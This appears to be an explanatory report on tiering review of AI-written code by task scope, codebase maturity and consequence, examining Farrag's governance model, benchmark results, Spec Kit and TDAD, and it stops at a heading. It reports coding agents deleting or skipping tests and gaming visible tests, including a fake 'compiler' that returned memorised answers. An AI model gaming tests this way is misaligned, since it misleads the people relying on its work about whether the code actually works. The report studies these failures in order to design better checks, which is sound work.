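# Matching oversight of AI-written code to task scope, codebase maturity and the cost of failure

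## What it means to vary oversight of AI-written code

Oversight of AI-written code consists of the checks a software team applies before the code reaches users and the means of undoing a change that goes wrong. Most of these checks are older than AI tools, since people write faulty code too. A change is any proposed edit to software, configuration or data, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Some teams put every change through the same checks. Others use tiered oversight, in which they sort changes into tiers and apply the same checks to every change in a tier.

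### From request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to stop people from guessing its customers' passwords. A developer gives a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads existing code, edits files and runs commands with little help, a one-sentence prompt, "Lock an account for fifteen minutes after five wrong passwords." This prompt leaves open whether a correct password resets the count and whether the lock also applies to the shop's phone app, which signs customers in through separate code. The developer could settle such questions beforehand in a specification, a written statement of what the code must do. Misunderstandings are easiest to fix at this point, because nobody has built anything on them yet. But a specification covers only the cases its writer thought of, and writing one doesn't ensure that the code complies.

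When the agent writes the code, it has to guess wherever the prompt leaves a gap. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), models still have trouble inferring what a user wants, following unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of an edit. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of a prompt that points out a bug in one piece of code when a sibling piece has the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both. In the shop's case, a less thorough agent locks the website's login but not the app's, which is arguably what it was asked to do, but attackers can keep guessing through the app.

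The agent submits its work as a pull request, a change to be checked before the team merges it into the shared code. (Meta's engineers call this a diff.) This triggers continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change, and a failure can block the merge. GitHub, which hosts much of the software industry's code, advises reviewers of AI-generated code to start with these automatic checks. They consist of tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected one, and static analysis, which searches the code for known kinds of error without running it. The checks catch code that does not compile, old features that the change has broken and libraries with known security holes, and they work equally well however many changes are submitted.

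Tests miss any behaviour they don't cover. This matters more with agents because the agent often writes the tests as well, so one misreading of the request can end up in both the code and its tests, and everything passes. GitHub also warns reviewers to look for tests that an agent has deleted or skipped instead of fixing the fault. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy used in the first version of Cognition's benchmark, which runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. If a test of the shop's account lock passes before the lock exists, it does not show that the lock works. Even a good test of the website's lock, though, would not show whether the lock works in the app.

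A project should sometimes refuse code even though it behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues describe a C++ project whose maintainer (the person who decides what goes into it) wanted all warnings to go through one new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, repeatedly used the helper for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, the warning will split in two. No test of present behaviour can catch this, and the maintainer had made it a reason to reject the change.

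In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure is old. They also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, and METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

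In review, someone reads the change. GitHub's questions for the reviewer mostly cover things that automatic tools check poorly: whether the code solves the right problem, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether a newly added package comes from a trustworthy source (or even exists, since models sometimes invent package names). A good reviewer of the shop's change might notice that anyone who knows a customer's email address can now lock that customer out on purpose. This flaw is in the request itself, so code that implements the request perfectly could still have it.

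Reviewers can miss errors too. They see the lines that changed and can easily overlook a line that should have changed and didn't, such as the one in the phone app. They also get tired, and some start rubber-stamping, which means approving changes without examining them. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes another difficulty, specific to AI authors. A reviewer usually knows which parts of the system a colleague understands well and can ask about anything odd. A language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, and the reviewer can't question it as they would a colleague.

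After approval, the team merges the change and releases it. Many teams release gradually, first to perhaps one percent of users, and watch error rates and complaints before releasing it more widely. This catches faults that appear only in real use. Suppose a supplier's software has been signing in to the shop every few minutes with an out-of-date password before trying the right one. The new lock shuts the supplier out, and someone calls to report it within the hour. But the release looks healthy despite the unprotected app, because the app produces no errors or complaints until an attacker finds it.

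If a merged change causes a problem, the team can revert it, which means undoing the merge. A revert restores the old code but may not undo the damage. Accounts that the faulty version locked may stay locked until someone clears the records, and reverting cannot recover stolen data. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that a team later undoes, is a common but incomplete measure of quality because it leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team fixed with a further change.

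### How good the code is, and how much of it there is

This checking would be unnecessary if the code were reliably good. The most direct evidence on whether it is comes from FrontierCode, Cognition's attempt to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than twenty maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over forty hours on each, and set the grading criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total across all the criteria, including lesser ones such as style and readability.

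Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026 with larger tasks and stricter grading. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines on average. Scores fell for every model that Cognition showed on both versions, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at launch, fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks and the grading changed at the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from each.

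About two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the figure from Anthropic's launch comparison, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, which governs how much computation a model spends on a task. The 49.1% score may no longer be the record, because OpenAI has since run GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the benchmark. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Sol nearly matches Astra at about a fifth of the cost, but gives no scores.

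The 49.1% score is *p* × *s*, where *p* is the share of solutions that clear every blocker and *s* is the average score among those solutions. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, 49.1% is the minimum share of changes that maintainers would merge, and the actual share is probably higher. If the acceptable solutions earned 80% of the available points on average, about 61% of all solutions would be acceptable. The score is therefore compatible with a model whose work a maintainer would usually merge, but also with a failure rate of up to about one in two.

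The test is harsher than everyday work for two reasons. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts short, about a third of the length of those in a comparable benchmark, so some failures occur because the model didn't guess a requirement that a fuller specification would have stated. The maintainers also picked difficult problems. Scores vary widely with difficulty even within the benchmark. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty, so a team can infer little about a particular change from a model's average score alone.

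Someone has to review all these changes, which is difficult because there are so many. Lu and colleagues describe AI-generated code as becoming the dominant path to production. Franzen gives $6.72 as the average cost of a FrontierCode 2.0 task with Fable 5.2 at its High setting. Half an hour of a professional reviewer's time generally costs more than that. According to JetBrains, the bottleneck is now reviewing code rather than writing it. An agent can produce thousands of lines in a few minutes, and a cautious reviewer will read every line if any of them could be wrong.

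JetBrains and researchers at Lund University worked with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more software professionals. They describe the problem as trust calibration, which means spending review effort in proportion to the risk of each part of a change when nobody can question the code's author. They propose how review tools should be designed, but a study of this size and kind cannot show how many defects such tools would catch.

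### What a team can vary, and by what

A team can adjust what it requires at three points in the life of a change.

- **Before the code, a specification.** This can be anything from one sentence to several pages of edge cases. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, restates his argument that development with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. Some requirements apply to everything, and a team can put these in a project constitution, a standing file of rules that every AI-generated change in the project must obey. The C++ project with the warning helper had instructions of this type, among them to create or edit tests unless an existing test clearly covers the change.
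- **Alongside the code, an executable contract.** This is a specification that a machine can check, such as a test suite that the team agrees before the agent starts. The timing is important, because an agent cannot shape such tests to fit its own misreading. For the shop, the contract might try five wrong passwords on the website and five in the app, and require a refusal on the sixth attempt in both. A contract can also restrict the edit itself. FrontierCode includes automatic limits on which files a solution may touch and how many lines it may add.
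- **After the code, review.** The team can demand no reviewer, one, two, or a specialist, and it can let an AI model do some of the reading.

The amount of oversight required can depend on the task's scope, which is how much of the system a change touches. A self-contained change stays within one function, a small named unit of code, whereas a cross-cutting change affects several modules or alters the interfaces between them. Agents now do both kinds of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that the company's engineers could not feasibly have completed without the new models.

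Codebase maturity refers to how established the code being changed is. A new codebase has few conventions and few users, while a mature one has a settled structure, conventions that may be unwritten, and other software that depends on it. GitHub singles out legacy codebases and large pull requests as cases where thorough review is critical.

Failure consequence is the harm done if a defect reaches users, from a cosmetic blemish to the loss of data or security. It differs from blast radius, which is how many systems or users one bad change can affect. A misaligned logo on the shop's front page has a large blast radius but hardly any consequence, while a fault that erases a single customer's records has a small blast radius but a serious consequence. Scope is a poor guide to either, since the account lock might take thirty lines in one file, yet those lines control who can get into every account.

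A uniform rule sets the same requirements for the account lock as for a documentation fix, such as correcting a misspelt word in the shop's installation manual. If the rule is a passing test run and one approval, the spelling correction has to wait for a reviewer, although hardly anything could go wrong with it. The account lock goes live once any one colleague has approved it, whether or not that colleague knows anything about login security. The team can make the rule stricter or looser, but only for both changes at once.

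Under a tiered rule, the team might merge the spelling correction as soon as the automatic checks pass, but require the account lock to have a written specification, agreed tests, a security specialist's approval and a gradual release. The team also needs a way to assign each change to a tier. Some teams use a risk classifier, which is a model or set of rules that does this.

That decision can go wrong in ways a uniform rule avoids. Suppose the edit to the manual changes a download address instead of correcting a misspelt word. It is still a documentation change, but readers who follow the new instructions will install whatever is at that address. A project constitution is also a text file, but an edit to it can alter all the code that agents write from then on. A classifier that uses only file type would let both edits through with little scrutiny, so a team has to state more carefully which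 features of a change count. One published decision guide does so with four levels of governance.

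## A decision guide by scope, codebase and consequence

In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Sabry Farrag of the University of East London calls this guide the Specification Governance Model. Farrag wrote it in response to conflicting research on AI coding tools. In several controlled studies, developers finished small, well-defined tasks 20–56% faster with the tools. But when the analytics company Faros AI examined data on more than 10,000 developers in 2025, it found that teams with high AI use merged nearly twice as many pull requests, took nearly twice as long to review them, and delivered software no faster or more reliably than before. Farrag blames weak specification more than weak models, so most of the guide covers what a team writes before the agent starts.

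### Four levels and four rules

Farrag orders the four levels by how tightly they constrain the agent.

- Review afterwards, with nothing written beforehand except the prompt, is enough only for boilerplate and well-known patterns.
- A natural-language specification, written in ordinary words, narrows what the agent may reasonably produce, but a model can interpret the same sentence differently on two occasions.
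- An executable contract is what Farrag recommends for most work in which an AI tool writes whole functions or more.
- A project constitution covers the most and costs the most to set up.

A team chooses the level of oversight by asking whether the task is self-contained or cross-cutting, whether the codebase is new or mature, and whether a defect would be cosmetic, break a feature, or cause a security or data incident. A self-contained change to new code needs only review afterwards if its defects would be cosmetic. A self-contained change to a mature codebase that could break a feature needs a natural-language specification and some targeted tests. A cross-cutting change that could break a feature, in either a new or a mature codebase, needs an executable contract that someone must approve before the agent starts. A cross-cutting change that could cause a security or data incident needs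 a project constitution.

Farrag expects teams to adjust these rules to their own tolerance for risk. The main recommendation is to vary the level from task to task within a single sprint, a fixed period of work that usually lasts a week or two.

### The economic argument for the levels

Farrag derives the levels from transaction cost economics, the study of what it costs people to make a deal and hold each other to it. Oliver Williamson gives a good summary in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). His central prediction is that different exchanges call for different kinds of governance. A bakery can buy flour on the open market because any mill's flour will do. But if a carmaker needs a press to stamp one particular door, the supplier can't use that press for anyone else and the carmaker can't quickly find another supplier, so either side can demand better terms when something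 unforeseen happens. Williamson expected firms in this position to sign longer contracts with safeguards or bring the work in-house.

Farrag treats each request to a coding agent as an exchange between a person who wants code and an agent that supplies it, and draws three propositions from the theory.

The first concerns asset specificity, which is how much value something loses outside its intended use. The shop's checkout code is built around its own database and delivery rules, so it would be nearly worthless to anyone else. Farrag proposes that as code becomes more specific in this sense, a team should move from reviewing it afterwards towards specifying it first.

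Behavioural uncertainty is the difficulty of predicting what the agent will do. The same prompt can produce different code on different runs, and an agent can break conventions that nobody wrote down. Complex tasks and large codebases make the agent harder to predict, and Farrag proposes that the specification should then move from ordinary language to a form that a machine can check.

The more often a team uses agents, the more time it should put into governance infrastructure such as a constitution, because the fixed setup time is spread over more changes. If a constitution takes forty hours to write, that works out to 24 minutes per change over a hundred changes but less than three minutes over a thousand.

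These propositions support the decision guide only loosely. Codebase maturity corresponds roughly to asset specificity, and scope to uncertainty, but frequency doesn't appear in the guide. It's hard to see how it could, since frequency describes the team and is the same for every task in a sprint. It can be a reason to write a constitution, but not a way to identify which tasks need one. Once the constitution exists, it applies to every later change, including trivial ones, with almost no extra effort. The top level therefore makes most sense as a requirement that the constitution already contain rules about the task's hazards.

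The guide uses consequence, but none of the propositions covers it. Williamson argued that high stakes matter because they tempt a partner to stop cooperating. That reasoning applies only to a partner who can be tempted, and Farrag denies that a coding agent can be.

### Does it matter that agents have no self-interest?

Williamson's theory assumes that at least some people are opportunistic, meaning they will mislead others for their own advantage. Farrag accepts that AI code generators have no self-interest or incentive to deceive, but calls the difference "functionally immaterial for governance design". Farrag argues that unpredictable output needs constraints and checks whether it comes from deceit or chance.

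Williamson thought a great deal depended on the assumption of opportunism. "But for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish," he wrote in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993). No contract can foresee everything, but honest partners could add one general clause promising to share all relevant information and to cooperate whenever they find a gap. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a standing instruction to do what the developer would want and to mention anything the developer ought to know, and if this worked, nobody would need executable contracts.

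It doesn't work reliably, as the account lock from the previous section shows. The agent that locked the website's login but forgot the phone app didn't report the gap because it hadn't noticed it.

Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, makes this objection in general form. He follows an instruction through five stages: what the principal intends, what the principal writes or says, how the agent understands it, what the agent decides to do, and what the agent actually does. Something can go wrong at each of the four steps between these stages, but opportunism enters only when the agent decides to depart from the instruction as understood. In Hodgson's example, a British assistant in an American company brought a document to her boss's attention, and the boss told her to "post it". She mailed it in good faith, but the boss wanted it on the noticeboard.

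So Farrag is right that a team needs governance even if its agents have no interests of their own. But Hodgson argues that measures against opportunism may do little about misunderstanding, which undercuts the claim that the cause doesn't matter. A manager who suspects misunderstanding rather than opportunism will explain more instead of monitoring more closely. In the shop's case, adding one sentence about the phone app to the specification would have helped more than any amount of extra monitoring of the website code.

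Misunderstanding and chance are probably not the only causes, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call an AI system "weakly strategic" whenever the reward it pursues differs from what people want. Such a system will increase its own reward even where this makes the result worse for the person, and it needn't be selfish in any human sense. A test suite can create this difference, because an agent can make the tests pass without doing the job.

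In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far coding agents do this. They set thirty programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a full specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would check a query that does both. The specification required everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program would pass both sets.

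Agents of every kind passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden test. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that tries and fails to make its features work together would produce the same gap. But some cases are hard to explain that way. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. The tasks required agents to build whole systems from scratch, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary changes. The models are also at least half a year old.

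Still, this matters for Farrag's third level. If an agent's errors were purely random, the team could safely show it every test in the contract, but if the agent tends to favour whatever the team measures, some tests need to stay hidden, particularly those that check how features interact. Farrag's rules call for executable contracts on cross-cutting changes that could break a feature, where interactions are most of the difficulty, but they don't require teams to hide any tests.

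### Five tasks from one sprint

Suppose the online shop's team plans the following work for its next sprint.

1. Add an animated banner to a loyalty page that the team began building this month. The change is self-contained, the code is new, and the worst likely result is an ugly banner. The developer can prompt the agent and review the result.
2. Make the old checkout skip public holidays when it estimates a delivery date. This affects one function in a mature codebase, and an error would give customers wrong dates. The developer writes a short specification, which has to settle whose holidays count when a parcel crosses a border, and adds tests for a few known dates.
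3. Let customers filter products by size on the website and in the app. The change touches the search service, its interface and both front ends, and a defect would break search. The team agrees an executable contract before the agent starts.
4. Delete a customer's personal data on request. The data sits in the order system, the mailing list and the support records, so the task is cross-cutting, and an error could expose or destroy data. The constitution must already say, for example, which invoices the shop has to keep and that no personal data may go into logs.
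5. Let support staff open customers' orders. At present the order page checks that the viewer is the customer who placed the order, and the agent has to change one line.

None of Farrag's four rules covers the last task, which is self-contained, sits in a mature codebase, and could at worst cause a security incident. Its scope and codebase would suggest a short specification and some tests, but that rule is for changes that could break a feature. The risk of a security incident would suggest a constitution, but that rule is for cross-cutting changes.

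Suppose the agent writes a condition that lets any signed-in user open any order. Support staff can open orders and customers can still open their own, so the two most obvious tests pass. But any customer can now read a stranger's name and address by changing the order number in the URL.

Measuring scope by what a change affects doesn't fix the guide here, because only the order page uses this check. The measure does matter for shared code. Farrag defines a cross-cutting task as one that affects multiple modules, interfaces or user flows, which can sensibly be read to include a one-line edit to a check that forty pages share. Teams that count only changed files would miss the scope of that edit.

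### The missing combinations

The permission check is one of several cases the four rules miss. Two kinds of scope, two kinds of codebase and three kinds of consequence make twelve combinations, and the rules cover six of them.

| Task | Cosmetic defect | Broken feature | Security or data incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, new code | Review afterwards | No rule | No rule |
| Self-contained, mature code | No rule | Natural-language specification and tests | No rule |
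| Cross-cutting, new code | No rule | Executable contract | Project constitution |
| Cross-cutting, mature code | No rule | Executable contract | Project constitution |

Interpolation can only partly fill the gaps. Suppose the levels are numbered from 1 (review afterwards) to 4 (constitution), and that a wider scope, a more mature codebase or a worse consequence never lowers the level a task needs. A self-contained change to new code that could break a feature then needs level 1 or 2, because the rules put a less serious task at 1 and a similar task in mature code at 2. A self-contained cosmetic change to mature code also needs level 1 or 2, while cross-cutting cosmetic changes could need anything from 1 to 3.

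The rules leave the widest choice of oversight level for self-contained changes with security or data consequences, where an error would do the most harm, and interpolation hardly narrows it. The rules allow level 2, 3 or 4 in mature code and any of the four levels in new code. A team with a new codebase could therefore let an agent write a password-reset function, glance at the result and truthfully say it had followed the guide.

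Farrag's note on the last rule may close part of this gap. Since nearly all code has some bearing on security, Farrag reserves the constitution for tasks that directly handle authentication (establishing who a user is), authorization (deciding what that user may do), payments, personal data or credentials for outside services. An executable contract is enough for routine checks on non-sensitive input.

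The order page's permission check is clearly authorization, but there are two ways to read Farrag's note. Farrag attaches it to the rule for cross-cutting tasks and wants it to keep most work fast, which suggests that it narrows that rule and leaves self-contained tasks where they were. But the note refers to tasks that handle things like authorization, with no condition on scope, and on that reading the permission check goes to the top level.

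At least one practitioner chose the broader version. A blog post with the same title as Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) adapts the guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. Its final decision table assigns "security-critical, regulated" work to the constitutional level without mentioning scope.

Even the broader reading leaves out some data-integrity incidents. For example, a shop might have a nightly job that deletes stock records older than 300 days, and an edit might accidentally change 300 to 30. By morning the shop would have lost most of a year's records, but the note wouldn't apply because the job handles no logins, payments, personal data or credentials.

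### Letting consequence override scope

The case for ignoring scope when the stakes are high rests on expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that a change contains a serious defect and *L* the loss if that defect reaches users. A check that catches a share *d* of such defects saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, and is worth doing if that saving exceeds the cost of the check.

Suppose the one-line permission change has a 1% chance of being wrong, and exposing customers' addresses would cost the shop £200,000. An hour of a security specialist's time that catches half of such errors saves £1,000 on average. Suppose also that the size filter, a much larger change, has a 20% chance of a serious defect, and broken search would cost £2,000 in sales. A check that also catches half of such errors saves only £200 on average. The check is therefore worth five times as much on the permission change,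 even though the filter is twenty times as likely to be faulty.

These numbers are invented, but the general pattern doesn't depend much on them. Scope mostly affects *p*, which can't exceed one. Consequence is *L*, which can range from almost nothing to the value of the company. A small scope can therefore reduce the expected loss, but often not enough to offset a severe consequence.

The main objection, which is also behind Farrag's note, is that if every change with some bearing on security went to the top level, nearly everything would go there and reviewers would soon be rubber-stamping it. So the override needs a narrow trigger. Farrag's list is a good start, but it should also include any change that could destroy or corrupt data the team can't easily restore. Teams also need to apply the list with common sense, since changing the font of a customer's name involves personal data but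 can't do much harm to it.

The override needn't bring in every available check, either; it can add only those that the particular hazard calls for. *Code Review That Scales* describes a scheme that scores a project on factors such as its number of users and the sensitivity of its data, then uses the total to select a tier of checks. A revision in September 2026 added risk overrides, because a project with a low score can still contain something dangerous. In its fictional example, a small internal tool scores low enough for the lightest tier but holds a credential that can change stored records. The override leaves the tool in that tier and adds two checks, one of what the credential allows the tool to do and one of whether the code's history has ever exposed it. The scheme grades whole projects instead of single changes, and a fictional example is no evidence that overrides prevent failures.

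The shop's permission line needs little extra work. The constitution might require every page to refuse access unless a rule grants it, and every change to an access rule to come with tests of who is refused. The contract then needs only four cases: support staff and the customer who placed the order get in, while other customers and people who haven't signed in do not. Testing with another customer catches the error described above. Hidden tests are of little use here because a reviewer can see whether a single line was written only to pass the tests, which no reviewer could judge as surely for the size filter.

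Under this arrangement, consequence sets the minimum strength of the checks, and scope determines how much work they take. The override adds little work because the changes it moves up are small, and a strict contract for a small change is short.

Most of the other empty cells are less troublesome. A self-contained change to new code that could break a feature can be handled with a sentence or two of specification and a test, and a cosmetic change to one function in mature code can be reviewed afterwards. Cross-cutting cosmetic changes are probably rare, since an edit to many modules can usually break something. If the shop renames a colour across sixty files and misses one, a page that still uses the old name may not load, so such a change is better treated as one that could break a feature.

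### The evidence behind the guide

The guide rests on a literature review and on the economic reasoning above. Farrag collected 312 candidate sources and kept 67, all published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 29 were peer-reviewed, 18 were preprints, 12 were industry reports and 8 were items such as blog posts and vendor documents. Farrag acknowledges that one team did all the screening and classification, with no independent second reviewer. Readers also can't check the full selection. The paper lists 68 references, but 19 of them date from before 2022, so at least 18 of the 67 reviewed sources are unidentified.

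Many of the studies are about older tools. Farrag notes that about 53% of the studies in an earlier review concerned GitHub Copilot, which began as a tool that suggests code while a developer types, and warns that results from its early versions may not hold for the agents of 2026. This matters for the rule that allows review afterwards, which Farrag supports with a 2023 experiment. In it, 95 developers wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. The result is evidence of speed on an easy task in new code, but not of how many defects review afterwards would miss.

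The review also fits the guide's questions poorly. Farrag concludes from the literature that whether AI tools help depends on how abstract the task is, how mature the codebase is and how experienced the developer is. The evidence on mature codebases includes METR's trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI tools. The guide keeps the first two factors as scope and codebase but replaces developer experience with consequence, even though Farrag reports that juniors and seniors struggle with AI code in different ways. Consequence belongs in the guide because expected loss depends on the cost of a failure as well as its probability, but that reasoning doesn't come from the reviewed studies.

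Nobody has tested the guide itself. Farrag lists tests of the three propositions as future work. The accompanying three-team pilot of Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for written specifications, didn't compare the four levels. A proper test would assign similar tasks to different levels and count the resulting defects and hours of work.

The closest outside evidence is about when specifications are worth the effort. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a study in which five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-generated banking services, one with an approved specification and design to check against and one without. They found about 52% of the known defects either way. With the specification, they took an average of 48 minutes instead of 27, but could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it, they had no requirements to cite. Five people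 are too few to rule out a modest effect on detection. But if the result holds up, a written specification helps mainly by improving the code the agent writes, rather than by helping reviewers find more defects.

The same study also bears on Farrag's claim that specification matters more than model capability. On a complex banking task, a weaker model gained about 21 percentage points from specification, while a strong model that already did well gained about two. These figures come from very few runs, but they suggest that the right level depends partly on the model, a factor Farrag's guide omits. InfoQ's own rule includes this factor. It recommends specification for hard, high-stakes systems that must last, when the model is capable but imperfect, and advises against it for throwaway scripts and tasks the model reliably gets right the first time.

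## Written specifications and executable contracts

Under Farrag's guide, a password reset for the online shop belongs at the top level, because it affects both the website and the app and a mistake could give a stranger access to a customer's account. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag gives two existing tools as examples of how a team might meet the heavier requirements. GitHub's Spec Kit takes an agent from a request to a written specification and then to code. Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD) turns a specification into tests and revises the result until it passes them.

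### A password reset in Spec Kit

Spec Kit is a free set of templates and commands that developers use inside a coding agent. Most of the commands have the agent write a text file that guides the next step. The package index ecosyste.ms dates the first release to 22 August 2025. According to GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the project's own guide, version 1.0.0 followed about a year later. The lead maintainer calls the version "just a number" and argues that agents have made it much easier to adapt to changes, so version 1.0.0 is not a promise of stability.

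Suppose the shop's team uses Spec Kit to let customers replace a forgotten password. The team begins with the constitution, which it has to set up only once per project:

> Sign-in rules apply equally to the website and the app. No page may reveal whether an email address belongs to a customer. Passwords and reset links never appear in logs.

Next comes the *specify* command, for which the developer describes what to build and why, but leaves out the technology. Here the developer types "Let customers who have forgotten their password choose a new one through an emailed link." The agent expands this into a specification, which, as Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit* describes, contains user stories that someone can test separately, edge cases, numbered requirements and assumptions. Part of it might read:

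> R3. A reset link works once and expires after 30 minutes.
>
> R4. The page shows the same message whether or not the address has an account.
>
> R5. A successful reset signs the customer out on all other devices.
>
> Open question: does a reset also lift the 15-minute lock that follows five wrong passwords?

An optional command, *clarify*, has the agent ask the developer such questions before anyone plans the work. Whether a password reset lifts the lock matters because a customer who has just been locked out is likely to click "forgotten password". If the reset doesn't lift the lock, the new password will seem not to work.

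The *plan* command adds the technical decisions:

> The website and the app call the same reset service. The database stores only a hash of each link's secret code, with its expiry time.

(A hash is a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original, so someone who steals the database can't use the links.) The *tasks* command then breaks the plan into small steps:

> T4. Write tests to check that the service refuses used or expired links (R3).
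>
> T5. Build the reset service.
>
> T6. Add the reset page to the website and the app.

Before the agent builds anything, the developer can run *analyze*, which checks the files against each other for contradictions and gaps. Here it should report something like this:

> R5 has no task. Nothing in the plan signs the customer out on other devices.

After the developer fixes the list, *implement* has the agent write the code to complete the tasks. A newer command, *converge*, has the agent compare the code with the specification, plan and tasks and add any unfinished work to the list. GitHub recommends repeating *implement* and *converge* until no unfinished work remains.

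### Rules a machine can check

Farrag counts a Spec Kit specification as an executable contract, which seems generous. GitHub also called specifications "living, executable artifacts" when it launched the tool in *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), but it meant that an agent can generate code from them. Farrag's own definition requires something a machine can verify. R3 is a sentence in a text file, and no program can run it. A program can run the tests from T4, but in this example the agent writes those tests itself after the developer has approved only the prose.

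To get an executable contract, the shop would have to stop the agent after T4, read the tests, and prevent the agent from editing them afterwards. GitHub suggests customising Spec Kit's templates to put tests before code or to require a security review of every plan. A team that accepts the defaults gets a natural-language specification with some tests.

The constitution has a similar weakness. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, described trying Spec Kit and two similar tools. Böckeler noticed that an AI model interprets Spec Kit's checklists, so there is no guarantee that it will follow them. In one attempt, the agent researched the existing code and wrote accurate notes about it, but then mistook the notes for a description of new code and built everything again, creating duplicates. At another point, it took a rule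 in the constitution much too far.

Teams can turn some rules into automatic checks. Continuous integration could test the shop's rule about logs by requesting a reset and then searching the logs for the link. It could test the rule about email addresses by requesting one reset for a real customer and one for an invented address, and failing the change if the two replies differ. A rule such as "keep the code simple" can't be checked this way, so someone still has to review for it.

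Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, worked on the problem behind Böckeler's duplicates. They describe agents in large codebases as "context blind", meaning the agents call functions that don't exist or break the structure of the system. Their version of Spec Kit looks up facts in the existing code at every stage and checks each intermediate file against the project. In 128 runs covering 32 features, these additions raised the average quality score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a language model gave the scores. The experiment measures the effect of adding lookups to a process that already uses specifications, so it can't show whether Spec Kit is better than an ordinary prompt.

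### How TDAD turns a specification into tests

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) applies executable contracts much more strictly. Its method produces prompts, the standing instructions for an AI agent's behavior, rather than application code. A team could use the same method to produce code.

One of Rehan's examples is a customer service agent that must confirm a caller's identity before it cancels an order and must never reveal personal data. The specification lists the tools the agent may use, its policies in order of priority, and a decision tree of what to do in each situation. It can also include examples that clarify vague terms. Without them, one test might require the agent to ask what a user means by "top customers" and another might require it to answer immediately.

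1. A coding agent converts the specification into tests. It may include a test only if it can point to the clause that requires the behaviour. It also puts fake personal data, such as an invented social security number, into the test records, so that a test can search the customer service agent's replies for it.
2. The system sets aside 30–60% of the tests as hidden tests. These mostly check the same rules with different wording or at the boundaries, such as an order exactly at the refund limit.
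3. A second coding agent revises the prompt. It runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause, makes the smallest edit that addresses the largest group, and tries again. In the experiments it had at most six rounds, with extra attempts when fewer than ten tests were failing.
4. Once the prompt passes every visible test, the system runs the hidden ones.

The system keeps the hidden tests in separate storage that the agent revising the prompt can't read, and gives that agent read-only access to the visible tests. This is more reliable than telling the agent not to cheat.

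### Mutation testing

Passing every test means little if the tests are too weak to detect faults. Mutation testing measures how well they do this by planting faults in the code. In the shop's password reset, a mutation tool might delete the line that marks a link as used. If all the tests still pass, none of them checks that a link works only once, and the team has found a missing test.

Mutation tools for ordinary code make small mechanical edits, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A prompt has no equivalent, so Rehan gives another coding agent a kind of fault to introduce, such as skipping the identity check, and has it rewrite the finished prompt accordingly. A separate probe confirms that the behaviour really changed, which it did for 87% of the intended faults. The mutation score is then

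*mutation score* = *faults that at least one visible test catches* ÷ *faults that change behaviour*.

In one run, a data analysis agent passed all its visible tests, then passed them again after Rehan's system altered its prompt so that it made up numbers. Tests for an incident response agent missed a comparable fault in both successful runs of its first version, where the faulty agent skipped looking up the written procedure for the incident. The pass rate would not have revealed either gap in the tests.

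Even a high mutation score measures only how well the tests catch the listed faults. Rehan also warns that excluding faults that did not change behaviour may make the tests look better than they are.

### The 24 trials

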